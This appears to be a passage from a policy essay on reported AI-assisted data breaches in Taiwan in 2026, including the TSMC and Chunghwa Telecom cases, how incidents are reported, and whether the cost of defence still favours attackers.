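By November, Taiwanese officials were blaming AI for a series of data leaks. Chou Chih-ho, deputy head of the Administration for Cyber Security, said on 12 November that AI was helping hackers and that more than ten companies had recently lost a total of about eight million personal records. That total, reported in *數發部：AI助駭客網攻 十多家企業共800萬筆個資外洩* (謝, 2026), is about 3,000 times the number of personnel records taken in July. Chou said Japan and South Korea had also had incidents.

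謝's article gives no evidence of what the AI did or how officials knew that the hackers had used it. Chou described AI-assisted hacking as an international trend, but that doesn't mean officials found agents' files in each case. The eight million records are therefore better evidence of the scale of the leaks than of how far AI was responsible for them.

In one of the best-known cases, someone offered to sell about 46,000 records of employees of the chipmaker TSMC. The company confirmed that information about some current and former staff had appeared on an outside website but had found no evidence that hackers had entered its own systems, so the case may not have involved a break-in at TSMC.

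After the alert of 31 August, two public bodies also reported incidents. Taipei's Geotechnical Engineering Office reported one in late September, and the foreign ministry's Bureau of Consular Affairs reported another in early November, after hackers got into its website system and some personal data leaked. It isn't clear whether the hackers used the kinds of system that the alert had told agencies to remove, so we can't say whether the agencies ignored the alert or the alert didn't cover the problem.

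Chou also explained that public bodies and certain other organisations covered by Taiwan's Cyber Security Management Act must report an incident within an hour. The travel company ezTravel, Bank SinoPac and the online retail company 91APP are not covered, so they report leaks to their own industries' regulators, which then inform the ministry. If a hacker used the same tool against a bank, a travel company and a government agency, the attacks would be reported to three different authorities, and AI agents can move between targets faster than these reports are passed on. The Taipei Times's call for better laws and closer cooperation is better supported here than it was in August.

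On 30 November, Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telephone company, said that outside hackers had used automated AI tools against one of its systems. According to BigGo Finance's *Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom Hit by Automated AI Hacker Attack* (2026), the hackers may have obtained about 46,000 records of people who had entered prize draws. The records may have included names, national identity numbers and telephone numbers, but not passwords or payment details. The outside investigators' findings would help in judging the company's account, because a company that has lost customers' data has some reason to emphasise AI, which makes the attack sound harder to prevent.

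The prize draws were from previous years. If Chunghwa Telecom no longer needed the entrants' details, deleting them would have taken very little effort and protected those people however skilled the attacker was. On 12 November, Chou similarly advised companies to collect less personal data.

### Whether defence is still expensive

Dream's argument also depends on defence still taking a lot of time and work. Someone has to find and repair even a familiar kind of weakness, and make sure that the repair doesn't break anything. The ministry's June report used figures from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find software flaws with AI, to show how slow this can be. Of 530 critical flaws that Anthropic had disclosed, software makers had fixed only 75, or 14%, by 22 May. Fixes took about two weeks to develop on average. The ministry concluded that the main difficulty had shifted from finding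 flaws to fixing them.

This supports Dream's view that defenders are falling behind, but most of the work Taiwan needed in July was of a different kind. An agency can turn off a forgotten testing function without waiting for a software maker to write an update. It is harder to find out that the function is there, and AI can make that search cheaper for defenders too. In Taiwan's second contest for finding flaws in software used by the government, organisers encouraged participants to use AI tools. Only five software companies had signed up by the end of July, though registration was still open.

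Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) had already predicted that AI would reduce the skill, time and money needed for an attack. It also argued that agents could help hackers without being better than people at everything, if they were faster or could cover more targets. But it left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

If Taiwan's agencies ran similar agents against their own systems, they could examine code that an outsider can't see, and they wouldn't have to hide what they were doing. They could find many of the same weaknesses before an attacker did, but they would still need enough people to repair them.
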